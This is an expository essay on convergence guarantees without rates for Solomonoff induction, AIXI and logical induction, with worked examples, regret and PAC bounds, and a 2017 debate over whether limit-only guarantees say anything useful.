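# Guarantees in the limit without convergence rates: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction

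## Three ideal reasoners and the complaint about their guarantees

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction are mathematical models of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction is a rule for predicting a sequence of data, AIXI is a rule for choosing actions, and logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. None of them is practical software. Researchers study them to learn what good reasoning would look like with unlimited computing power or, for logical induction, with a finite amount of computation each day for infinitely many days.

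All three have theorems showing that they perform well. Many of these are limit guarantees, meaning that some quantity converges as time goes to infinity, typically an error going to zero, with no bound on how long this takes. Someone who runs such a reasoner for a week, or for a billion years, cannot work out from the theorem alone how large the error is at the end. In 2017 this became the subject of an argument about logical induction, though most of the disputed points also apply to Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

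### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next bit in a string. It uses a universal machine, which can run any program, and feeds it a random program whose bits are chosen by tossing a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. Each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the programs whose output begins with x. (Each program counts only up to the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x. Otherwise the sum would include the same program many times, with different extra bits at the end.) The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

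Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program that fits is "print 01 for ever". Another is "print 01 five times, then print 1 for ever". If the first takes 20 bits to write and the second takes 35, their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−35), a ratio of 32,768 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next bit is a 0 would be about 0.99997. If a 1 turned up instead, the first program would drop out of the sum and only the second would remain. The real M does this with all programs together, so no one has to guess in advance what sort of pattern the data will have.

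M is the *universal semimeasure*. It is only a semimeasure because some programs print x and then never print anything again, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to slightly less than one. Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted mixture of hypotheses, M(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), where ν ranges over every *lower semicomputable* environment. These are the (semi)probability distributions whose values an algorithm can approach from below, without being able to report how close it has come. The number w_ν is the *prior weight* of ν, its share of the mixture before any data arrive. It is roughly 2^(−K(ν)), where K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object on the fixed universal machine. A million alternating bits have a very small K, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because the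 shortest program has to contain roughly the whole list.

The headline theorem is that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, then with probability one M's forecast for the next bit converges to the forecast of someone who knew that distribution from the start. (Solomonoff also put a finite cap on the expected total of the squared errors over all time, which is more than convergence but still gives no timetable.)

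M is uncomputable. Evaluating M(x) would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. We can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far. This total rises towards M(x), but we can't always tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print x and add a large weight. Even without the halting problem, the sum would be impractical to compute, because there are about 10^30 programs even at the short length of 100 bits.

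### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is what one gets by attaching the same mixture to an agent that acts. In each round the agent picks an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. The hypotheses are now programs that take in the agent's actions and print percepts, and each again has weight 2^(−ℓ). Call the resulting mixture ξ. AIXI picks the action that achieves the maximum in

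V(h) = max over a of Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(h, a, e) ],

where h is the history so far and V is zero once the last round is over. In words: for every possible action, average over what might come back, count the reward, add the value of carrying on in the best way from there, and take the action with the highest total. (There are versions with an infinite horizon, in which later rewards count for less.)

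A toy case shows how the recursion leads an agent to explore. Lever A always yields half a point. Lever B yields either one point every time or nothing every time, and the mixture gives those two possibilities weights of 1/4 and 3/4. With one round to play, B has an expected value of 0.25 and A is worth 0.5, so the agent pulls A. With ten rounds to play, pulling A throughout yields 5 points. Trying B first yields 10 points if B always yields a point and 4.5 if it never does (one wasted round, then nine pulls of A), for an average of 5.875, so the agent tries B. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the formula already includes the value of finding out which kind of lever B is. AIXI makes the same calculation with all programs as candidate environments instead of these two.

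AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own mixture by definition, so we can infer little from that alone about how well it does in its actual environment. The main theorem on this question, proved by Hutter, is conditional. If there is a single policy whose average reward approaches the best achievable in every environment in a class, then an agent that maximizes expected reward under a mixture over that class will also approach the best achievable average reward. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet this condition, because in some of them a single wrong move can permanently deprive the agent of reward.

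AIXI is uncomputable because ξ is. Even if ξ were computable, AIXI would be impractical, because looking m rounds ahead means searching a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially with m.

### Logical induction

Both models assume, as ordinary probability theory does, that the reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the problem. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1+1=2. The laws of probability require that whatever follows from a statement be at least as probable as the statement. A perfect Bayesian therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even before computing it.

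Mathematicians hold graded opinions about open conjectures, and some of those opinions are quite refined. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction for outsiders, gives the example of the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which attach probabilities to statements about class numbers in number theory. But there had been no agreed standard for when such probabilities are reasonable. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed one in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

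Their standard describes a market in which, on each day n, the reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. The price is both the probability it assigns to the sentence and the amount at which it will buy or sell a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner gets new information from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of proved sentences, which grows each day. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), compares this process to a community of mathematicians and programmers whose proofs the reasoner is waiting for.

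A *trader* is a strategy that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at the announced prices. These amounts must be continuous functions of the prices up to and including that day's. An algorithm must be able to write out the day-n strategy in time polynomial in n, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many shares stay unsettled for a very long time, so the definition of *exploitation* depends on what a trader's holdings and cash would be worth each day under every assignment of true and false that is propositionally consistent with what the deductive process has produced so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

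Suppose the reasoner prices every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, then sell another. Each sale brings in 50 cents and costs a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. Waiting keeps the trader's risk bounded. If the trader sold a share every day without waiting, the number of unsettled sales could keep growing, and for all anyone had proved, every one of those digits might be a 7. Because the patient trader's profits would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded, a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 10 cents, provided that late digits of π are hard to predict.

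That proviso matters because a computer can find the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader could calculate it and bet accordingly. For 10 percent to be the right price on day n, the sentence must be about a much later digit, such as the one at position 2^n, which no known method can compute fast enough.

The criterion is related to the Dutch book argument, a classical argument for probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept individually but that together lose money however things turn out. The argument is that only a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability is safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that their criterion weakens this requirement. A logical inductor need only withstand betting schemes that an efficient algorithm can construct, and it may lose some money to them.

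Unlike M and AIXI, a logical inductor can be computable. The 2016 paper gives an algorithm, LIA, that meets the criterion for any deductive process. Each day LIA searches for prices at which a weighted combination of the traders it has considered so far can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, and announces those prices. The traders' continuity guarantees that the search succeeds. The search is brute-force, and MIRI described the algorithm from the start as "computable (though inefficient)".

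The best choice for a headline theorem is probably the one showing that a logical inductor can learn a pattern of provable sentences before their proofs appear. If a polynomial-time program writes down one provable sentence a day, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of that sentence will not appear until very long afterwards.

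### The complaint

The paper drew attention outside MIRI. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed his blog's readers to it as a major 130-page work on a question his commenters kept raising. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that LIA wastes its resources and does not decide what to think about, and that its good properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

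The last of those admissions affects some of the most striking claims. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors dominate the universal semimeasure, meaning that they give every finite string of bits at least some fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. Logical inductors are computable and M is not, but the inductor's probabilities in this result are the ones its prices approach as the days go to infinity, which no one ever gets to use. Garrabrant (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter conference version of the work, promises universal induction from experience "given enough time to think", but the theorem leaves open how much time is enough.

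The paper's list of desirable properties for a reasoner includes a warning about this. Suppose a program prg can output only one number when run on the input 7. A reasoner might put 100 percent on both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" until the day it can run the program, and then correct itself. If it treats every such pair this way, its beliefs are consistent in the limit, but on any given day infinitely many of them are absurd. This is why the paper also has theorems, like the one about outrunning proof, on the probability the reasoner gives the nth sentence on the nth day. They rule out a reasoner that keeps making the mistake with every new pair a simple program can list, though they too hold only from some unstated day onward.

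In 2017 a critic who signs as Rob made this the main point of a Tumblr post. Tarn Fletcher linked the post on a discussion forum for this kind of research, and Rob joined the thread under the account name IAFF-User-240. He argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak, because we learn nothing about how an algorithm behaves at any finite time from knowing that it satisfies the criterion. His main reason was that each pattern can have its own waiting time, and there need not be a day by which all the waiting times have ended.

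Vanessa Kosoy replied with a long defence of the paper. She had generalized the trader construction from logic to forecasting in a paper of her own. Several others joined the discussion, and not all of them agreed with her.

People in the thread disagreed about whether the criterion "no efficient trader wins without bound" picks out good reasoners or lets in so many bad ones that meeting it means very little. Nobody disputed the proofs or thought that LIA was a practical algorithm. Kosoy compared logical induction with Solomonoff induction and ordinary Bayesian learning, where the wait for good predictions also depends on the prior weight of the right hypothesis. If she is right, Rob's complaint either applies well beyond one 2016 paper or proves too much.

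## What a guarantee can say about time

Whether Rob's complaint is fair depends partly on the kind of theorem. There are several kinds of guarantee about how a learner's errors behave over time, and a learner can satisfy one while badly failing another. To compare them, let e_n be the learner's error at step n, a nonnegative number such as the distance between a forecast and the true probability, or the reward an agent gives up by acting as it does.

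### Limits, and one waiting time for all cases

A limit guarantee has this form:

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: e_n ≤ ε.

A guarantee in the limit means that for every tolerance ε, however small, there is a step N from which the error stays within ε. The proof may show only that N exists, so N could be 12 or a number too long to write down.

When the data are random, a learner's errors can converge to zero in more than one sense. *Almost sure* convergence means that the sequence of errors goes to zero with probability one. Convergence *in probability* is weaker, because it requires only that, for each tolerance, the probability that the error at step n exceeds it goes to zero as n grows. Suppose a learner errs at step n with probability 1/n, independently of the other steps. This learner converges in probability, because 1/n goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli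 lemma the learner makes infinitely many errors with probability one.

Most of the theorems about Solomonoff induction and logical induction cover infinitely many cases at once, such as every computable sequence or every trader. If e_n(x) is the error in case x, there are two ways to extend the definition:

Pointwise: ∀ε > 0 ∀x ∃N ∀n ≥ N: e_n(x) ≤ ε.

Uniform: ∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀x ∀n ≥ N: e_n(x) ≤ ε.

Pointwise convergence is "for every tolerance and every case, there is a waiting time". Uniform convergence is "for every tolerance, there is a waiting time that serves every case". Uniform convergence implies pointwise convergence. With finitely many cases the converse holds too, since we can take the longest of the waiting times, but infinitely many waiting times may have no longest one. (The order of two quantifiers is easy to get wrong. According to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, Augustin Cauchy's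 1821 textbook contains a theorem now widely regarded as false, and the usual diagnosis is that he confused these two kinds of convergence.)

The "easy raven problem" in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) is an example in which no method can converge uniformly, that is, within the same number of observations in every possible world. An inquirer wants to know whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if there is a non-black raven, she will eventually see one. She can answer "yes" until she sees a non-black raven and "no" from then on. This method eventually settles on the truth in every possible world. But suppose that 1,000 observations were always enough. A world with only black ravens and a world in which the first 1,000 ravens she sees are black and the next is white yield the same first 1,000 observations, so after those observations any method gives the same answer in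 both worlds and is wrong in one of them. The same argument works for any other number.

Lin also describes a "hard" version of the problem, in which a white raven may stay hidden forever. Two worlds with different right answers can then produce the same data for all time, so even pointwise convergence in every world is impossible. He advises finding out which kinds of convergence a problem allows and holding methods to the highest of them. On that view, lacking uniform convergence isn't a flaw in a method when no method could achieve it, but this doesn't make the remaining guarantee any more useful to someone with 1,000 observations.

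### Rates and totals

A convergence rate is a stated function r, never increasing and tending to zero, such that

∀n: e_n ≤ r(n).

A convergence rate is a stated function r(n), tending to zero, such that the error at every step n is at most r(n). A rate implies a limit guarantee. The function has to be stated because one exists for any bounded error that converges to zero (let r(n) be the least upper bound on the errors from step n onward), so knowing only that one exists adds nothing to the limit guarantee.

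The rate r is computable if an algorithm can evaluate it. We can then find a waiting time for any tolerance ε by computing r(1), r(2) and so on until the value drops below ε. The running totals that approach Solomonoff's M(x) from below have no computable rate, because we could use one to compute M, which is incomputable.

A rate can also depend on the case. The raven inquirer's error is exactly zero from the first non-black raven onward. This rate is fully explicit, but to use it she would need to know when that raven will appear.

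A total error bound is a stated number B such that

Σ e_n ≤ B, summing over all n from 1 to infinity.

A total error bound of B means that all the errors the learner will ever make add up to at most B. If every mistake counts as 1, the learner makes at most B mistakes, but the bound doesn't limit when they happen. A learner that errs exactly ten times satisfies a bound of 10 whether its last mistake comes at step 10 or at step 10^100.

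A bound B on total error implies a limit guarantee, because at most B/ε steps can have an error above ε, and after the last of them the error stays within ε. But it implies neither a rate nor uniform convergence. For example, suppose a predictor always forecasts 0 on infinite bit sequences that contain at most one 1. It makes at most one mistake on any of these sequences, so the same total bound holds for all of them. The 1 can come arbitrarily late, though, so no single waiting time is long enough for every sequence.

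A bound B on the total error gives a rate for the average, because the mean error over the first n steps is at most B/n. If the errors never increased, the latest error would be no larger than the mean, so B/n would bound it too. B gives no rate for individual errors only because they can increase, as when a learner predicts well for a billion steps and then badly. Solomonoff's bound on the total expected squared error is a guarantee of this kind.

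A convergence rate does not imply a finite total error either. Suppose a learner's error at step n is exactly 1/log n (using the natural logarithm and starting at step 3). This rate is computable, and the error falls below 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and below 0.01 after about 3 × 10^43. But the errors up to step n add up to more than n/log n minus a constant, which grows without bound, so the total error is infinite.

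### Regret and sample complexity

For agents that collect rewards, researchers usually compare the agent with a better-informed one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define regret as the expected reward an agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy. With R(T) for the regret after T steps, a regret bound is a stated function f such that

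∀T: R(T) ≤ f(T).

A regret bound guarantees that, up to any time T, the agent has lost at most f(T) in total. The bound is useful if f is sublinear, meaning that f(T)/T goes to zero, because the average loss per step then vanishes. For a choice among K levers with unknown payoffs, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT). With ten levers and a million pulls, a regret of √(KT) is about 3,200 points, or 0.003 points per pull.

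Unlike a limit guarantee, a regret bound limits the total loss at each finite time. It doesn't determine when the losses occur, and they may never stop. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an example with two levers. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has lost only 20 points, so its regret is logarithmic, which is excellent. But its error doesn't converge to zero, because it still pulls the bad lever at every power of two.

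Conversely, if the loss at each step goes to zero, so does the average loss, and regret is sublinear, though at no stated rate. This holds only when we measure the loss against what the better-informed agent earns. An agent that has fallen into a trap may be doing the best it still can while its regret grows by the same amount at every step. Leike and his coauthors therefore assume that the environment allows recovery when they derive a regret bound.

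Sample complexity counts bad steps instead of adding up losses. Let e_n(x) now be the gap in environment x between the best achievable value from step n onward and the value of the agent's own policy. As defined by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, the sample complexity is the smallest number Λ for which

∀x: P( number of steps n with e_n(x) > ε is more than Λ ) < δ.

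A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, whatever the environment, the chance is below δ that the agent falls short by more than ε on more than Λ steps. The tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are fixed in advance. For an agent that knows its environment is one of N candidates, Lattimore and his coauthors prove a bound that grows roughly as N log² N. Their bound, too, limits how many bad steps there are but not when they occur.

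A PAC bound does not imply convergence. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that an agent can satisfy a PAC bound for ε while staying ε/2 short of optimal performance forever. Many algorithms behave much like this because they stop learning once they are within ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent that loses 0.05 points a step has lost 50,000 points after a million steps.

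Dann and colleagues prove that, if ε is small enough, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite sample complexity for every pair of levers that give random rewards. Suppose lever A gives a point with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5. A learner with finite sample complexity will, with high probability, pull B only a limited number of times. Now suppose B gives a point with probability 0.7 instead. There is some chance that its early pulls go as badly as they would at 0.5, and that the learner then abandons B and loses an average of 0.1 points a step for ever. Even a small chance of this makes the expected regret proportional to T. A learner with sublinear expected regret therefore has to keep trying both levers for ever, and every pull of the worse one counts as an error.

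Their proposed remedy, Uniform-PAC, is to bound the number of errors at all tolerances together:

P( ∃ε > 0: number of steps n with e_n > ε is more than F(1/ε) ) ≤ δ,

where F is a stated polynomial. In words: "with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit on the number of errors holds at every tolerance simultaneously". If F grows no faster than about 1/ε², then with that same probability the agent's error converges to zero and its regret is at most of the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. (There's no conflict with the lever theorem, because *expected* regret also includes the runs in which the guarantee fails.) Dann and his coauthors give an algorithm that achieves this for tasks with finitely many states that restart after a fixed number of steps. They call the criterion a new "gold-standard", but even here the last error above a given tolerance can come arbitrarily late.

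### Properties of the tail

A *tail property* is a property of an infinite run that no change to finitely many steps can affect. Convergence is a tail property: if a learner's error goes to zero, it still goes to zero when the first 10^100 answers are replaced with nonsense. Leike's thesis describes the optimality notions it considers for general agents as tail events, and concludes that "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy" for any finite time. This fits poorly with the usual practice of discounting later rewards. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first hundred steps carry more than 99.99 percent of the total weight, and a tail property places no constraint on any of them.

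"The total error is finite" and "regret is sublinear" are also tail properties, as long as the losses at each step are bounded. A rate with an unstated constant is one too, because if e_n ≤ C/√n for some C, a long bad stretch at the start only makes C larger. A theorem constrains the early steps only if it gives explicit constants. Lattimore and colleagues prove such a bound for N candidate environments, with constants that include a factor of 2^16. With two candidates, a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound permits more than a billion bad steps. For most purposes a bound this large is no more useful than a limit, although researchers can try to lower it.

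### Two ways to find a root

Rob's own illustration, in the 2017 thread about logical induction, was about finding a root of a function, a number at which the function equals zero. Newton's method starts with a guess, follows the tangent of the curve down to zero, and takes the point it reaches as the next guess. For x² − 2, whose positive root is √2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. The errors are about 0.09, 0.002 and 0.000002, and the next is about 10^(−12). (The method needs some conditions on the function and the starting point, which hold here.)

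The other method is to list the rational numbers in an arbitrary order, try one per step, and keep whichever has come closest to making the function zero. If we stick to positive numbers, this also converges to √2, because there are rational numbers as close to √2 as we like and each has a place on the list. But the list might begin with a billion numbers above 1,000. How long the method takes to get close depends on the order, and no time limit holds for every order. Rob thought that such a method meets the definition of convergence but defeats its purpose, which he called trolling. He thought the logical induction algorithm, which also works through an arbitrary list (of traders), has the same defect.

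Kosoy argued first that it is trivial to prove that trying all the rationals converges, whereas it was not at all obvious that anything could meet the logical induction criterion, so the proof that something does is valuable even if the criterion is too weak by itself. Her second answer was that listing the rationals is contrived in a way that the construction of an inductor is not, though she granted that this was a subjective judgement.

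Her first answer seems right to me as a defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a finite reasoner any more information. Her second answer is stronger than she claimed. Suppose we list the fractions between 0 and 2 by the size of their denominators. There are at most q(q+1) of them with denominators up to q, and one of these lies within 1/(2q) of √2, so after n steps the error is at most a small multiple of 1/√n. Putting the same list in a sensible order therefore gives us a rate, though a much slower one than Newton's method. An inductor might likewise do better with a sensible order of traders. Rob's objection to the criterion still stands, because a theorem that holds for every order can't include a rate that only some orders have.

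| Guarantee | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise limit | The error goes to zero in each case | How long any case takes |
| Uniform limit | One waiting time serves all cases | How long that is |
| Convergence rate | A bound on the error at each step | Whether the total is finite; the waiting time, if the rate is not computable |
| Total error bound | The sum or number of all errors | When they occur |
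| Regret bound | The accumulated loss up to each time T | Which steps the losses fall on, and whether they stop |
| Sample complexity | The number of steps worse than ε, with high probability | When those steps come, and all shortfalls smaller than ε |

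## How Solomonoff induction bounds its total error but not its timing

In 1978, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors of Solomonoff induction's forecasts, summed over all time, come to at most about 0.69 times K(μ), where μ is the distribution that generates the data. The method therefore has a total error bound, though people often describe it as having only a limit guarantee. The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. No computable function gives, for every error tolerance, a time after which the errors stay below it, even when the data are all zeros.

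### From a prior weight to a total

The proof starts from the form of M as a weighted mixture, M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x). None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true distribution μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), for every string x.

The usual name for this property is *dominance*. However long the data become, the probability that M gives them never drops below a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives them. (For the version of M that runs random programs, this holds up to a constant factor, which adds a constant to the bounds below.) Taking logarithms gives

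ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

Averaging the left-hand side over all strings x of length n, weighted by their true probabilities μ(x), gives D_n, the *relative entropy* between μ and M. This is a standard measure of how much worse M describes data from μ than μ itself does. Every number in the average is at most K(μ) · ln 2, so D_n is also at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every n.

This limit covers all n steps together, and the next task is to divide it among them. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so D_n is the sum of the expected values of d_1, d_2, …, d_n, where d_t is the relative entropy between the two forecasts for bit t alone. If μ gives a 1 the probability y and M gives it z, then by a standard inequality 2(y − z)² ≤ d_t. The left side is the squared error at step t, counted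 once for the forecast of a 1 and once for the forecast of a 0. Calling it s_t and adding up, we get

Σ E[s_t] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, summing over all t from 1 to infinity.

Hutter points out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the argument relies only on M's dominance. Any Bayesian mixture therefore has a bound of the same kind, ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

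Suppose the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits. The total is then at most 693, so the expected squared error is 0.01 or more on at most about 69,300 steps. An error of that size means the forecast is typically off by about 7 percentage points. After a million steps, the average squared error per step is below 0.0007. But the bad steps could all come at the start or be scattered over any stretch of the future.

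To use the bound, we need only an upper limit on K(μ), not μ itself. If we knew that some program of at most one megabyte generates the data, the expected total error could not exceed about 5.5 million. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) also bounds the total in the actual run, measured by a closely related distance. The probability that this total exceeds K(μ) · ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than 0.00005 for c = 20.

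For a sequence without randomness, such as the binary digits of π, we can count mistakes. By dominance, M never gives the first n bits of the sequence a probability below 2^(−K(μ)). Whenever the correct next bit has a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole string at least halves. This can happen at most K(μ) times before the probability reaches that minimum. If K(μ) is 1,000, someone who always bets on the more probable bit under M will make at most 1,000 mistakes in total. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that we can't expect better with binary data because each step can reveal at most one bit of information about the environment.

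With random data, even someone who knows μ will guess wrong some of the time, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't directly limit how many extra wrong guesses M leads to. If the chance of a wrong guess at step n were about 1/n² with μ and about 1/n with M, the squared differences would have a finite total, but the expected number of mistakes would be finite with μ and infinite with M. Hutter's *New Error Bounds* rules this out. It shows that M leads to fewer than H + √(2EH) extra mistakes in expectation, where E is the expected number of mistakes with μ and H is the relative entropy, which is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. If H is 693 and E is a million, the excess is below 38,000.

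### No timetable, even for zeros

The complexity of the all-zeros sequence is a small constant, so the probabilities that M gives to a 1, summed over all steps, are also at most a small constant. Even so, no computable function that tends to zero bounds M(1 | n zeros) from above for every n.

The reason is that the probability of a 1 cannot fall faster than a certain uncomputable quantity:

M(1 | n zeros) ≥ 2^(−K(n) − a),

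where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n, and a is a constant. The proof, which Hutter gives in the appendix to his 2007 paper, builds new programs out of old ones. Take any program p whose output begins with n zeros. Put in front of it a fixed routine and the shortest program for n, so that the combination runs p until n zeros have appeared and then prints a 1. The combination is longer than p by K(n) + a bits, so its weight is 2^(−K(n) − a) times the weight of p. Every program that contributes to the probability of n zeros thus has a partner that contributes to the probability of n zeros and then a 1. Adding up all the partners gives the inequality.

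Now suppose an algorithm could compute a rate r(n), tending to zero, with M(1 | n zeros) ≤ r(n) for all n. Given any k, we could search for the first n at which r(n) drops below 2^(−k), and call it n_k. The inequality then requires 2^(−K(n_k) − a) < 2^(−k), so K(n_k) must be greater than k − a. But the search routine and the number k together form a program for n_k, whose length is at most 2·log₂ k + b for some constant b. Whatever a and b are, these two bounds contradict each other when k is large enough. For example, if a and b are both 100 and k is 1,000, K(n_k) has to be above 900 and at most 120. Hence there is no such algorithm.

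This is mathematically related to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes" itself describes that number. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) uses the same idea to prove that any computable lower bound on K stays below some fixed number. It also considers the largest lower bound on K that never decreases, which goes to infinity, but more slowly than any unbounded computable function. The best possible rate for M on the all-zeros sequence is 2 to the power of minus that function, up to a constant factor.

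A sparse set of large numbers with very short descriptions keeps the rate so slow. A typical number near a million has a K of 20 bits or more, so after that many zeros the probability of a 1 is at most about one in a million. But 2^20 (1,048,576) needs little more than a description of the number 20, which takes about 9 bits, so the probability of a 1 jumps to about 1 in 400, leaving constants aside. The number 2^(2^20) has more than 300,000 digits, but its description is only slightly longer, so the probability jumps again there, nearly as high.

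Such jumps are rare. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that on a computable sequence the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The error also has a lower bound at every step. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the probability of a wrong prediction goes to zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum, so it can't, for example, keep falling as fast as 1/t².

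Hutter calls the simple values of n "magic" and partly defends the jumps. He points out that programmers expected trouble on 1 January 2000 and that some natural processes follow the powers of two, but he concedes that nothing special happens on most such dates. He adds that we seldom know exactly when a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points would smooth out the jumps. This argument applies to predicting the sunrise, but not to a sequence whose first bit we have seen.

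Hutter's 2007 paper also gives an upper bound on the error at a single step, which he describes as essentially the only one he could derive. If the shortest program that prints the first n bits has length L, the probability of a wrong bit at step n is at most a constant times 2^(2L − K(n)). For the all-zeros sequence, L is a small constant and the bound is good at most steps. For a sequence with L = 1,000, the bound is useless until K(n) exceeds 2,000, which requires n to have at least about 600 digits. It becomes useless again at any later step where n is simple enough that K(n) falls below 2,000. Hutter writes that, after a fixed number of observations, the bounds on total error "give no guarantee on the next instance".

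Narrower predictors do better. For example, if we assume that the data are independent tosses of one biased coin, the expected error at step n falls in proportion to 1/n. Chernov and colleagues say that the universality of M prevents useful statements about particular times. A mixture that covers every computable regularity must assign some probability to a change at every describable moment.

### A mistake that waits for a program to halt

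The jumps on the all-zeros sequence are false alarms. With a small change to the environment, Solomonoff induction makes an actual mistake, and no computable function of the environment's complexity can bound when it happens.

For any program p of length ℓ, an environment can simulate p and print a 0 for every step that p runs. If p halts, the environment prints 1s from then on. A fixed routine together with p generates this sequence, so K(μ) is at most ℓ + c for some constant c. If p halts after T steps, the data are T zeros followed by ones forever. After T zeros, M gives a 1 probability 2^(−K(T)), up to a constant factor, and this probability is below one half for all but finitely many values of T. Apart from those exceptions, the predictor wrongly predicts a 0 at the switch, however much depends on that forecast.

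Suppose there were a computable, nondecreasing function g such that the last mistake in any environment μ came no later than step g(K(μ)). We could then find out whether p ever halts by running it for g(ℓ + c) steps, or up to the largest exceptional value of T if that is longer. If p were still running, it could never halt, because halting later would cause a mistake later than g allows. This would solve the halting problem, so g can't exist.

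For example, suppose the environment goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and prints a 0 for each one that is the sum of two primes. At the first even number that isn't, it switches to 1s for ever. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A short program generates this sequence, so the total error bound is small. But anyone who could compute a time by which the last mistake must have occurred could settle the conjecture by checking the even numbers up to that point.

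This is consistent with the total error bound, which depends on the length of the program. If p has 1,000 bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1,000 mistakes, including the one at the switch. The waiting time depends on how long the program runs, and even a short program can run for an extremely long time before it halts.

### Errors still to come

After a stretch of data, the original bound is of limited help, because it includes mistakes that have already happened. Chernov and colleagues derive bounds on the future errors alone. They use the conditional complexity K(μ | x), the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when it gets the past data x for free. After l observations,

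Σ E[s_t | x] ≤ ( K(μ | x) + K(l) ) · ln 2 + constant, summing over all t > l.

This total shrinks as the past reveals more about μ. In the main example, every observation is a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel, and the same random-looking picture appears every time. The complexity of this environment is about 6.3 million bits, because its program has to contain the picture, so the original bound allows millions of errors. But any sensible predictor would expect a repeat after seeing the picture a few times, and the new bound shows that M does. Given the first picture, "keep printing this" fully describes the environment, so the new bound allows only a constant number of further errors.

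The bound would be false without the term K(l). Chernov and colleagues show this with a sequence of l zeros followed by ones for ever. Given a past of exactly l zeros, a short program can describe the environment, because the length of the past is the time of the switch. So K(μ | x) is a small constant. Yet the relative entropy at the next step is at least K(l) · ln 2, up to a constant, because nothing in the l zeros indicates that the switch comes next.

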